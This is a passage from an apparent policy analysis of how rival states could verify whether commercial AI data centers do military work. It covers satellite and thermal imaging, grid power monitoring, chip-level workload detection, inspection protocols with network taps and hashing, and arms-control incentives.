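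A match would be strong evidence of copying, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence that the models are separate. The ministry could train its model on millions of answers from the civilian one, a method called distillation, which passes on abilities without copying the weights. It could also show the inspector one model and use another. Even if the models were entirely separate, the company's researchers might share their methods with the ministry.

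### Freezing a copy

A ministry could instead accept one copy of a civilian model and agree never to replace it with a newer version. This would cost little beyond the chips to run it, but the model would become outdated. A copy made in early 2025 would have missed that year's rapid improvement in models' hacking ability. An old model might remain good enough for years for translating documents or finding faults in vehicles.

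The agreement would also have to prevent anything from being sent back to the company, including prompts, fine-tuned weights and reports of the model's mistakes. The American arrangement already keeps the department's prompts from Anthropic. But because Anthropic responds to the department's feedback, military experience may still influence later models.

Freezing is easier to check than separate training. When the company delivers the model, both sides could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. An inspector could later recalculate it and check that it matches. This would work only if the agreement also banned fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Hardware that lets data pass in only one direction could help prevent return flow, although it wouldn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

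A matching fingerprint shows that the ministry still has the original file, but not that it is using that file or that it has no newer model elsewhere. Civilian and military users would also still share a model, so freezing it would do little to reassure a rival that feared what the existing model could do.

Freezing the military's model helps more with the law-of-war argument, which depends partly on whether a data center is still updating that model. If the company could credibly show that it would never send the ministry another version, an enemy would have less reason to attack the campus.

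### Forbidding military use by contract

A company could refuse to let any military use its models, which would go much further than Anthropic's two restrictions. The company would lose sales, and the armed forces would lose a supplier. Anthropic's dispute with the government gives some idea of how much revenue a company could lose. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, far more than its Defense Department contract was worth. That estimate included lost business with civilian agencies and defense contractors.

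The company could show an inspector its customer list and billing records. These would reveal a defense ministry that bought the service openly, but perhaps not a contractor that used it on the ministry's behalf. Once a customer has the weights on its own machines, the company can show the inspector little. If the company publishes the weights, it doesn't even have a complete list of users.

The Defense Department faced a version of this problem when it tried to remove Claude. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that the designation covered only work done directly for the department, so contractors could keep using Claude for other customers. Under that reading, each contractor would have to separate its military and civilian uses. The appeals judges accepted Hegseth's broad exclusion partly because it avoided the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of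 investigating every possible use by every major contractor. A foreign inspector would have much less access to those contractors than the department does.

A government can also pressure a company that refuses. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its models, and the dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated". So a rival would have little reason to trust a company's ban unless the government had promised to respect it.

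## What can be learned from outside a data center

A rival that suspects the imagined campus of doing military work can photograph its buildings, measure their heat, study their electricity supply and track what the company buys. Measurements from a distance can often show whether a large site is computing, and sensors on the power supply may be able to detect training. But measurements of power or heat cannot distinguish a ministry's job from a bank's if both run the same program, so evidence about the customer has to come from people and documents.

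### Satellite images

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a large AI data center produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually extends outdoors. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI recognizes these sites by looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A warehouse may be just as big, but it has trucks and loading bays around its edges.

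The image resolution an analyst needs depends on what they want to see. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 meters wide, enough to show cleared land and new roofs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends pixels of 50 centimeters or less for identifying equipment, and Epoch AI uses 30 centimeters or less to count cooling fans.

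Epoch AI estimates power from the fans. It used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. It multiplies that by the number of units, then allows for heat that doesn't come from the computers. At one building in Omaha, for example, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in the building's permit gives almost exactly the same figure.

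Most estimates are less accurate. The specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the other figures it had for comparison, but this makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned it using the same reference data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

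Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power also requires knowing which chips it uses, because some chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* credits that site with 237 megawatts of computing equipment and the performance of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* credits a Chinese site with 170 megawatts but the performance of only 81,000 H100s. By these figures, Omaha gets about 1.8 times as much computing from each megawatt. An analyst who guessed the wrong chip could badly misjudge a site's capacity even with a perfect power estimate.

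Images are better for checking claims about construction. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image taken that month showed that the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the metal frame didn't seem close to completion until August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15. The parties to a treaty could use such images to check that a state had built only what it declared.

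A finished data center changes little on the outside, but a satellite image can sometimes show that it is running. In its *Satellite explorer*, Epoch AI judged that one building at Horinger was operating in August 2026, partly because of colored smears over its cooling fans. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan blade appears in a different place in each color.

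Finding an undeclared site is harder than studying a known one. Epoch AI estimates that its database misses roughly half of the world's AI computing, and warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. A closed military site capped at 7,900 chips, as in the earlier treaty example, would need only about 16 megawatts and could be confused with many ordinary buildings of that size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a catalog of verification methods, cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which it says is probably an undercount.

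### Heat

An infrared satellite camera can detect warm equipment at night, when ordinary satellite cameras capture very little. Resolution has been the main limit. The Landsat-8 satellite's thermal images have pixels 100 meters wide, so the Ajman data center, with a planned footprint of 100,000 square meters, would fill about ten of them. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has 3.5-meter pixels, and the same footprint would fill about 8,000.

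SatVu, which operates HotSat-2, advertises a service in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that uses heat from a data center's chillers, substation and cooling plant to detect when it starts running. The claim is plausible for a site the analyst has already located, because the analyst can compare its heat before and after startup. But SatVu sells the images, and the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of data centers as a topic for future research.

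Researchers disagree about whether heat would expose a hidden site. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call infrared imaging particularly promising for this because chips' heat is hard to mask. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) is more doubtful, because clouds interrupt coverage and the detectable signal depends on how a site spreads its heat. The HotSat-2 satellite also records wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, which are shorter than the wavelength of around 10 micrometers at which objects near room temperature radiate most strongly.

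Even a perfect thermal image would show only how much heat a site gives off, not what it is computing. A cryptocurrency mine and an AI cluster that each draw 100 megawatts release the same amount of heat.

### Electricity supply

A meter on the incoming cable measures a site's power far more accurately than a satellite can. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a study of how to find undeclared computing, cites an American meter standard with accuracy classes of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%. On a 1-gigawatt campus, an error of 0.2% is 2 megawatts, or 4% of the ministry's share.

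*How to Catch a GPU* notes that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, which a rival government is unlikely to get without an agreement, and that some sites generate their own power. Wasil and his co-authors mention espionage as a way to get grid data. They see electricity use mainly as a way to detect large violations, because nobody yet knows how to convert it precisely into an amount of computing.

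A site's total energy use can put an upper limit on undeclared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that hidden jobs can only add to that total. Suppose the company declares jobs that need at least 900 megawatts on average, and the meter shows an average of 950. Undeclared jobs could be using up to 50 megawatts, and the maximum amount of hidden computing is what the most efficient possible program could do with that power. This limit is loose because the declared jobs might need all 950 megawatts.

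In this example, the gap equals the ministry's whole share of the campus. But there would be no gap if the company declared the ministry's jobs accurately except for the customer's name.

The pattern of power use over a day reveals more about the type of work. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as thousands of chips running at or near full power for days or months, so its hourly power use is steady, like that of an industrial load. Power use for inference rises and falls with users' requests. A rival with hourly power data might therefore be able to tell a site used only for training from one that serves the public.

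The imagined campus runs both training and inference. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a shared pool of chips on which inference has priority and training uses whatever is left. The two kinds of work partly fill in each other's gaps, so total demand is smoother than either would produce alone. Sharing keeps expensive chips busy, but it also makes the hourly pattern of power demand harder to interpret.

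### Detecting training from its rhythm

Training also causes much faster changes in power use. In each step, which lasts about a second, the chips first calculate how to change the weights and then exchange their results, which uses roughly 30% less power. When thousands of chips do this at the same time, a facility's power use rises and falls enough that grid operators treat it as an engineering problem.

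Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a way to find this rhythm with one meter for the whole facility. An overheating chip or a congested cable can slow every step, so looking for a fixed frequency works badly. Their program instead cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second slices and measures how strongly power fluctuates at each frequency in each slice. It then traces the strongest fluctuations from slice to slice, with a penalty for sudden jumps in frequency. A training run produces a path whose frequency changes slowly, whereas inference produces scattered fluctuations.

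The program detected at least 96% of simulated training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute recordings that had no large training run. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was perfectly steady but only 23% when it varied moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second blends the high and low phases, and ordinary billing data is recorded far too infrequently.

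A false-alarm rate of 1% per recording is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a site with no large training run would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues addressed this by combining the evidence from many recordings. Over 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test gave three false alarms.

They also tested ways an operator could disguise the training. The most effective disguise escaped detection in 13% of runs after a day, but in a small experiment it needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model. An operator with plenty of chips might accept the extra computing, and untested disguises may work better.

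The researchers simulated all of the power data. Their training simulation drew on published measurements of real systems, but they had to build their own model of inference and could not check it against a real facility. Real measurements are scarce. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) surveys measurements of AI jobs on chips, servers and racks, and notes that some public records of data center jobs leave out power. The 96% figure is therefore a reason to run a trial, but the task could be harder at a real site.

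The method detects a regular cycle, which isn't always caused by training. Large batches of inference and a chip's power controls can produce a similar cycle. Equipment that smooths the load for the grid could remove the cycle even if nobody meant to hide anything.

A small military training run would probably go unnoticed anyway. In most of the simulations, the large run used 90% of the facility's peak computing power. Four smaller training runs, which together used 5%, were part of the normal background, and 5% is the ministry's entire share on the imagined campus.

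The inspecting side would own the proposed tamper-resistant meter, so the host would have to agree to its use. The sensor sits outside the computing equipment, but a rival could not use it from across a border.

### Measurements made at the chip

Researchers have had more success with real data from inside a facility. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million readings a second, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling.

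The software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power at the end of each step, when the chip updates the weights. Memory speed limits this update, so the chip draws less power while it waits for data.

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. An improved version of the software caught at least 99% of the traces for three of the disguises without having been given examples of them. It caught 48% to 88% of the traces for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule designed for that disguise. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. These are good results, but they all come from one chip, and the largest model had only 21 billion weights.

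In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. They collected nine of these readings once a second in 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their software was 98.2% accurate overall, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs.

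Accuracy also depended on the hardware. Software trained on one type of data center chip was consistently more than 90% accurate on another, but software trained on consumer chips was often less than 50% accurate on data center chips. An inspector would therefore need to train the software on examples from hardware much like the host's.

The chips' records have another weakness because the operator controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that hardware stops the operator from changing the readings. A separate probe avoids this problem but requires access to all the monitored chips, or at least to a sample of them.

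None of these results transfers to measurements from a satellite or a distant power line, where the signals of thousands of chips are mixed. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that classifying chips' activity from measurements such as power use was "likely difficult" if a state was trying to hide it. The newer studies make that judgment look a little too pessimistic for sensors inside a cooperating facility, but they give no reason to revise it for a rival with no access.

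### Network traffic

Most of the data a training cluster moves travels between chips inside the site, so the volume of outside traffic is a poor sign of training. *How to Catch a GPU* describes this traffic as modest and intermittent, consisting of dataset downloads, software updates and saved copies of the model. A site with no outside connection has no such traffic to observe.

Military inference can use even less bandwidth. At around four bytes per token, Maven's nearly two billion tokens a day would average less than 1 megabit per second, which an ordinary home connection could carry. Nobody could find that traffic by its volume on a campus that serves millions of customers.

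The destination of the traffic is more informative. A private cable from the campus to a defense ministry would be strong evidence of a military customer, though it wouldn't show how many chips the customer used. If the ministry's encrypted traffic travels over the company's own network, it leaves the building mixed with other customers' traffic.

Cooling machinery also produces noise and vibration, and computers emit weak radio signals. These fade with distance and mostly show that machines are running, so a rival who already knows where a site is learns little from them.

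### The imagined campus from outside

The campus shows how far power is from revealing the customer. The earlier count of 500,000 chips used a round figure of 2 kilowatts each. Suppose instead that each chip and its share of the server use 1.4 kilowatts, and that cooling and other equipment add 20%:

1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ (1.4 × 1.2) = about 595,000 chips

If the ministry still has 5% of the campus, it now has about 30,000 chips. A 10% error in the power estimate changes the total by about 60,000 chips, twice the ministry's share. The total also depends on the assumed overhead of 20%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says a site's total power is typically about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment, which would make the overhead 30%.

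| What the rival knows | Estimated chips on the campus |
| --- | --- |
| Exact power, 20% overhead | 595,000 |
| Exact power, 30% overhead | 549,000 |
| Power to within 10%, 20% overhead | 536,000–655,000 |
| Power to within a factor of 1.4, 20% overhead | 425,000–833,000 |

The figure of 1.4 kilowatts is reasonable but not precise. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports an estimate of 751 megawatts and the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors for Amazon's New Carlisle site, which is 1.6 kilowatts per equivalent processor.

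Even if the rival could measure the campus's power use to the nearest watt and count its chips exactly, it could not work out that 30,000 of them belonged to the ministry rather than to a drug company. If another customer took over the ministry's chips, power use might not change.

Outside estimates are more useful once the ministry has a declared site of its own. Even with an error of a factor of 1.4, a rival could easily tell a 50-megawatt site from a 200-megawatt one, so it could notice if a closed military site had four times its permitted number of chips. It could not reliably detect a 20% excess from images.

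### Who the work is for

Military and civilian work often don't differ physically, unlike training and inference, which involve different operations. If a ministry and a news agency use the same model to translate the same article on the same kind of chip, the chips perform the same operations. The two jobs differ in the contract and in what people do with the translation.

Differences in content are a partial exception. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from how a model divided its work among specialized parts. A close enough measurement might therefore identify a military customer from its prompts. But this would expose what the customer was working on, so no ministry would willingly permit it. The measurement also can't be made from orbit.

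Even the main user of a known site can be uncertain. For the Omaha site, Epoch AI estimates power and computing in some detail but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". It says agreements to rent computing at a particular data center are often secret, and sometimes nobody outside knows each customer's share.

The security measures a customer requires are better clues. Classified work may require an approved secure room, cleared staff, special guards or a separate entrance. Satellite images can show fences and gates, and building permits may include blueprints and the owner's name. These clues aren't conclusive, since banks and AI companies also pay for strong security, and military work that needs only a locked cabinet may produce none of them.

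Records of chip purchases can help reveal hidden computing capacity. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a country's AI chip imports with the number of chips its declared sites need. If the declared sites held 2 million chips and trade records showed 2.1 million, a rival could ask where the other 100,000 were. Local production and older chips would make the count less certain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes tracking chips as likely to be more reliable than searching for hidden data centers. Purchase records are less useful for finding hidden customers, because a chip bought by Amazon could serve any of its customers.

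Contracts and leaks can identify the customer directly. The US Navy announces some of its cloud orders, and leaks to journalists exposed how Unit 8200 and the wider Israeli army used commercial clouds. Observers did not discover either arrangement by monitoring a data center's power use.

A verification agreement could encourage such disclosures. Wasil and colleagues point to an American program that rewards people who report financial crimes. In 2016, three insiders exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards. Someone who reveals secret military work to a foreign state would face much greater danger, so the comparison probably overstates how many would come forward.

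*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives human sources similar importance. It treats whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work as three layers of verification, each of which might detect a violation on its own. It ranks satellite images and other public information as less robust supplements. Whistleblower programs are also ready to use now.

### How much a clue is worth

Even a good clue can leave a rival unsure if military work is rare. Bayes' rule shows how much a clue should change its opinion. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the odds before seeing the clue by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the clue is at a military site than at a civilian one:

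new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose 5% of similar data centers host military work, so the odds that this campus does are 1 to 19. The rival then discovers specially guarded rooms, which are ten times as likely at sites with military work. The odds rise to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%, so the campus is still more likely to be purely civilian.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 data centers host military work. If half of those 50 and 5% of the 950 civilian sites have guarded rooms, a rival will find guarded rooms at about 25 military sites and 47 or 48 civilian ones, so only about a third of the guarded sites are military.

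To be 95% sure, the rival needs odds of 19 to 1, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 360. For a clue found at 90% of military sites to be that strong, it could appear at only one in 400 civilian sites. A genuine signed contract might meet that standard, but a fence does not.

| Likelihood ratio of the clue | Probability of military work |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 34% |
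| 100 | 84% |
| 360 | 95% |

If a power meter detects 96% of training runs with a 1% false alarm rate, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 96 for training. At a site with a 5% chance of hosting a large training run, one alarm would raise that probability to about 83%. But the alarm's likelihood ratio for military work is close to 1, because a ministry's training run draws power in the same pattern as a company's. If the site also had a 5% chance of serving a military customer, the alarm would leave that probability near 5%, unless militaries were more likely than other customers to train models there.

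Several weak clues can add up, since two independent clues with a ratio of 10 each have the same effect as one with a ratio of 100. But guards, fences and secure rooms often appear together because one cautious customer, possibly a bank, asked for all of them. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would make the rival far too confident.

The absence of a clue is only weak evidence that a site is civilian, which is a serious problem for an agreement on separation. Among the 1,000 data centers, about 927 have no guarded rooms, and 25 of those still host military work. Finding no guarded rooms at a site therefore lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that it hosts military work only from 5% to 2.7%. A host that knew which clues its rival was looking for could also avoid the obvious ones, which would make their absence even weaker evidence.

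## What inspectors could verify inside a data center

If a host state let foreign inspectors into the imagined campus, they could learn far more than they could from satellite images or power readings. Researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might confirm that a company's records of its computing are complete and true without reading its customers' data. Showing that none of the recorded work is military is harder, and most of the technical designs don't cover it.

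*Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks verification into four claims: the declared jobs ran as described, they obeyed the rules, the known data centers ran nothing else, and no hidden data centers exist. Inspectors inside a data center can test the first three claims but can do little about hidden sites.

### The verification sequence

The most complete plan is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It assumes that the host government may be colluding with all of its companies to cheat, and that the inspecting state may be trying to steal the host's secrets.

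The host first declares the campus and the number and type of its chips. Inspectors count the chips, seal the equipment and install cameras. They can examine a random sample of racks instead of every one. If the host had tampered with 1% of the racks, and an examination always revealed tampering, checking 300 at random would expose at least one tampered rack with 95% probability. A capable state might defeat a seal, so Cankaya would also monitor who enters the building and what they touch.

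Next, the inspectors record the traffic. Data enter and leave the campus as light in glass fibers. A splitter, which can be as simple as two fibers fused together, sends a copy of the light to a device called a network tap. If a customer asks the company's model to translate a page, the tap receives the request and the reply mixed in with everyone else's traffic.

This traffic contains trade secrets and private data, so the recordings stay with the host. The tap sends the inspectors only a hash of each batch, a short code computed from the data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash, but if the host later changed even one character of its stored copy, the hash would no longer match. This commits the host to its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will ask about. The host also receives a copy of everything the tap sends out, so it can check that the tap isn't leaking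 secrets. The host then writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which jobs.

Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The host feeds the matching data into a sealed room on the campus that holds three small computer systems, one from the host, one from the inspectors and one from a third party. Each system confirms that the data match the hash, then runs the translation again with the declared model, a step called re-execution. The chips that do the heavy computing receive the request but not the recorded answer, so they can't copy it. If the three systems agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two states investigate.

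If a fraction p of the records is false, the probability that n random checks find at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of records are false, 100 checks have about a 10% chance of finding one, 1,000 have a 63% chance, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. These figures hardly depend on the total number of records, so a bigger campus doesn't require more checks.

The last step is to confirm that the declared jobs account for all of the computing. Traffic samples can't do this alone, because a hidden training run could last for months without sending anything outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) acknowledges that its tap would not directly stop hidden work, though it would make the results hard to get out.

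To find the hidden work itself, inspectors would compare what the chips could have done with what the host says they did. At 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilization, the campus's 500,000 chips perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Inspectors would need a very accurate estimate of utilization. If they assumed 40% and the true figure was 42%, they would miss 8.6 × 10²³ operations a day, as many as the ministry's 25,000 chips perform.

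Inspectors could also fill the machines' memory with random numbers, leaving no room for a hidden program, and then ask for some of the numbers back to check that they are still stored. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the fast memory in a group of servers and hours for their drives, so it suits occasional checks.

A cheating host might try to send results past the tap by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks that holding such leaks below kilobits per second is much more realistic than stopping them completely. At one kilobit per second, leaking a model with a trillion weights would take about 500 years. But the same leak could carry about 2.7 million tokens of text a day, enough for many target coordinates. So the system would be much better at containing a secret frontier model than at preventing small military jobs.

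### Which parts exist in late 2026

Nobody appears to have built the whole sequence, although many of its parts exist.

| Step | What exists | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declare, count and seal | Long experience with missiles and nuclear material | A seal that no capable state could defeat |
| Record traffic | Commercial taps, and a prototype that removes hidden messages from traffic | A version with fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram |
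| Commit by hash | Standard mathematics, and laboratory designs for fast hashing | A commercial product |
| Re-execute | An exact replay of a model with 4 billion weights | An efficient replay of frontier models, and a sealed room that rivals accept |
| Account for all computing | Sensor tests on single chips, and early tests of filling memory | A reliable estimate of what a busy campus should be able to do |

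The taps are the most mature part. Frankfurt's stock exchange operator used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and about 100 American service providers use a similar product for legal wiretaps. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their device in a few months.

Re-execution is difficult because computers round as they add, so adding numbers in a different order can slightly change the result. A cheating host could hide messages in these small differences. Cankaya's solution is to record the hardware, the software, the way the job was split among chips, and the number of requests the chips processed together. Only this number changes while the model runs, so the extra record is small.

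For the final step, Gargiulo and Kulp's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including when training was hidden inside declared inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) warned that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments with disguised training are a start, but they also used only one chip.

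Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique, might eventually replace the sealed room by letting the host prove that a job ran as declared without showing the data to any foreign machine. In one test, a single chip needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens, a job that normally takes less than a second. At that rate, 3,000 such proofs would occupy 100 chips for about seven hours. That is feasible, but frontier models are much larger.

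Harack and colleagues think verification devices outside the chips could be ready in months, but that new security features inside the chips would take years to spread.

### What this would prove about military use

If every step works, the inspectors know that the declared model translated the page and that no undeclared job ran alongside it, but not whether the page came from a news agency or an intelligence service. Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect.

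To call the translation civilian, the two states would first have to agree on what counts as military. A job that the defense ministry pays for directly is easy to classify. A weather forecast that both the navy and the fishing fleet use is harder, as is a contractor's design for an engine that could power airliners or bombers. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compare this problem with chemical weapons inspection. An inspector who finds sarin has found a violation because sarin has no civilian use, but AI chips can train medical models or cyberweapons, so an inspector has to use judgment.

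Inspectors would also need to know who the customers are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies use their billing records and chip allocation logs to calculate how much computing each customer uses, and report the totals to the US government twice a year. A separation agreement could use the same method. If the customers' totals added up to the campus's total, the ministry could not use 25,000 chips without appearing on the customer list.

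A military customer might appear under the name of a contractor or a bank. It can also spread its work among several cloud companies, which would then have to share information to see the full amount. The companies could hash their billing records to guard against later changes, but hashing would not correct a false name already in the records.

The content of the jobs might show whether they are military when the billing records don't. An AI program in the sealed room could read the sampled jobs and report only whether each looked military. Researchers have built early versions of such programs. One can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits what it can leak.

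Even a good program would miss military jobs that look ordinary. Suppose 5% of the records are from the ministry's jobs. If the program detected every military job, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it detected only one in 100, the inspectors would need about 6,000 checks for the same chance. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of civilian jobs, those 6,000 checks would flag about nine jobs for closer inspection, of which about six would be civilian.

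A ban on all military work is especially hard to verify because even a small job violates it. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* could check a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, for example, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. A rule that allowed a little military work on civilian sites would be easier to enforce, but less useful to a lawyer who wants an enemy to treat those sites as purely civilian.

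### Closed military sites

If the ministry has moved its chips to its own site, inspectors in one design apply the whole sequence to the civilian campus. They treat the ministry's site as a closed military site, where they only check the number of chips against a cap.

The cap depends on the largest training run the rival is willing to risk. At the speed and utilization assumed earlier, a site would need about 7,900 chips to perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, and about 80 to perform 10²⁴. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The highest limit would allow about 79,000 private chips, more than three times as many as the ministry uses.

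A cap on the number of chips weakens over time. Suppose that after two years the army has replaced its 7,900 chips with ones that are 2.5 times as fast. If better algorithms continued to cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, each operation would also achieve nine times as much. If a second capped site joined the same training run, the total would double. Together, the two sites could train a model that would have required 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations when the states signed the agreement, which is 45 times the original limit. To restore the original protection, the cap would have to fall to about 350 chips across both sites.

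Regularly lowering a cap on total speed could offset faster chips and better algorithms. Limiting the site's outside bandwidth could make it harder to train a model across two sites, because they would have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model. At one megabit per second, sending one full-size update for a trillion-weight model would take about 185 days. Maven's reported text traffic on the top-secret network would fit within that limit, so much military inference could continue unaffected, but the limit would be too strict for video or satellite images. Compressing the updates would weaken the limit, and guards would have to stop people from carrying drives between the sites.

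The cap also fails if the army has an undeclared second site. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that around a million AI chips worldwide might have no traceable owner. It finds that satellites can reliably spot an unconcealed site with about 10,000 H100 chips, but that a site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's, and that 100 chips fit in a shipping container. So a state could easily hide another 80 chips, and perhaps another 7,900.

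Counting chips at a military site resembles inspections that rivals have accepted before. Under the 1987 missile treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched the trucks that left. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that treaties between two states relied on the states' own inspectors 95% of the time. Under a US-China agreement, each country would therefore probably send its own officials to count the other's chips.

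### Managed access at both sites

In the other design, inspectors examine both sites under managed access. These are agreed rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The ministry's site would have taps and a sealed room, like the campus. Inspectors might receive hashes and a verdict that the site had not trained a forbidden model, without learning what its models were for.

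Nuclear researchers have built machines on the same principle. To confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design, a system called CIVET analyzes radiation readings and shows inspectors only whether the object passed. But in three decades, they have not built electronics that rivals would both trust, beyond very simple circuits. Manufacturers can sabotage a chip by changing the chemistry of its silicon, which leaves its layout looking normal. Cankaya would therefore let each side use its own computers and compare their answers, and would rely on shared equipment only where it is as simple as a glass splitter.

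Leaks would matter more at the ministry's site than at the campus. An inspector's machine could reveal one bit by deliberately causing a fault, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Harack and colleagues propose running the checks in a neutral data center that both states built and guarded. This would keep foreign computers off a base, but the ministry would have to send copies of its secret data to the neutral site.

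| | Closed military site | Managed access at both sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the rival learns about the military site | Its location and the number of chips | Also whether sampled jobs obeyed the rules |
| What could go undetected | Any job the chips can handle | Small jobs, or jobs that look permitted |
| Main danger to the host | The rival knows where to attack | The rival may also learn military secrets |
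| How soon states could start | Soon, since counting is familiar | Probably after years of development |

The closed-site design depends heavily on correctly identifying customers, because any military job left at the campus breaks the agreement. Under managed access, an agreement that limited only training could treat military and civilian customers alike, so inspectors would not need to identify them. A rival that mainly fears a secret frontier model would therefore prefer managed access. A closed site with a low cap would be enough for a rival that mainly wants to know which buildings serve the military.

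### Why states refuse inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states often fail to limit their weapons even when a deal would save both sides money. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they give the inspecting state a military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Their model compares the temptation to cheat with the risk of losing the deal. A simplified version, which leaves out the discounting of future gains, is:

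(s + d × (1 − s)) × reward ≥ s × gain − cost

Here s is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. In the model, a success always becomes known. The reward is what the state gets from keeping the deal, and the gain is what new weapons would bring it.

Suppose s is 10%, the reward is 10, the gain is 40 and the cost of arming is 1. The temptation to cheat is 0.1 × 40 − 1, or 3. If the rival detects 10% of attempts, the state's expected loss from cheating is 1.9, so it cheats. Deterring it requires a detection rate of about 22%. But if the state could not safely accept inspections that detect more than 15% of attempts, no deal would work, even though both sides would be better off with one.

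The history of arms control mostly fits. Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections because they might expose its military weaknesses, and France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weak. The most successful limits of that period applied to battleships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor by itself.

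### Distinguishability and integration

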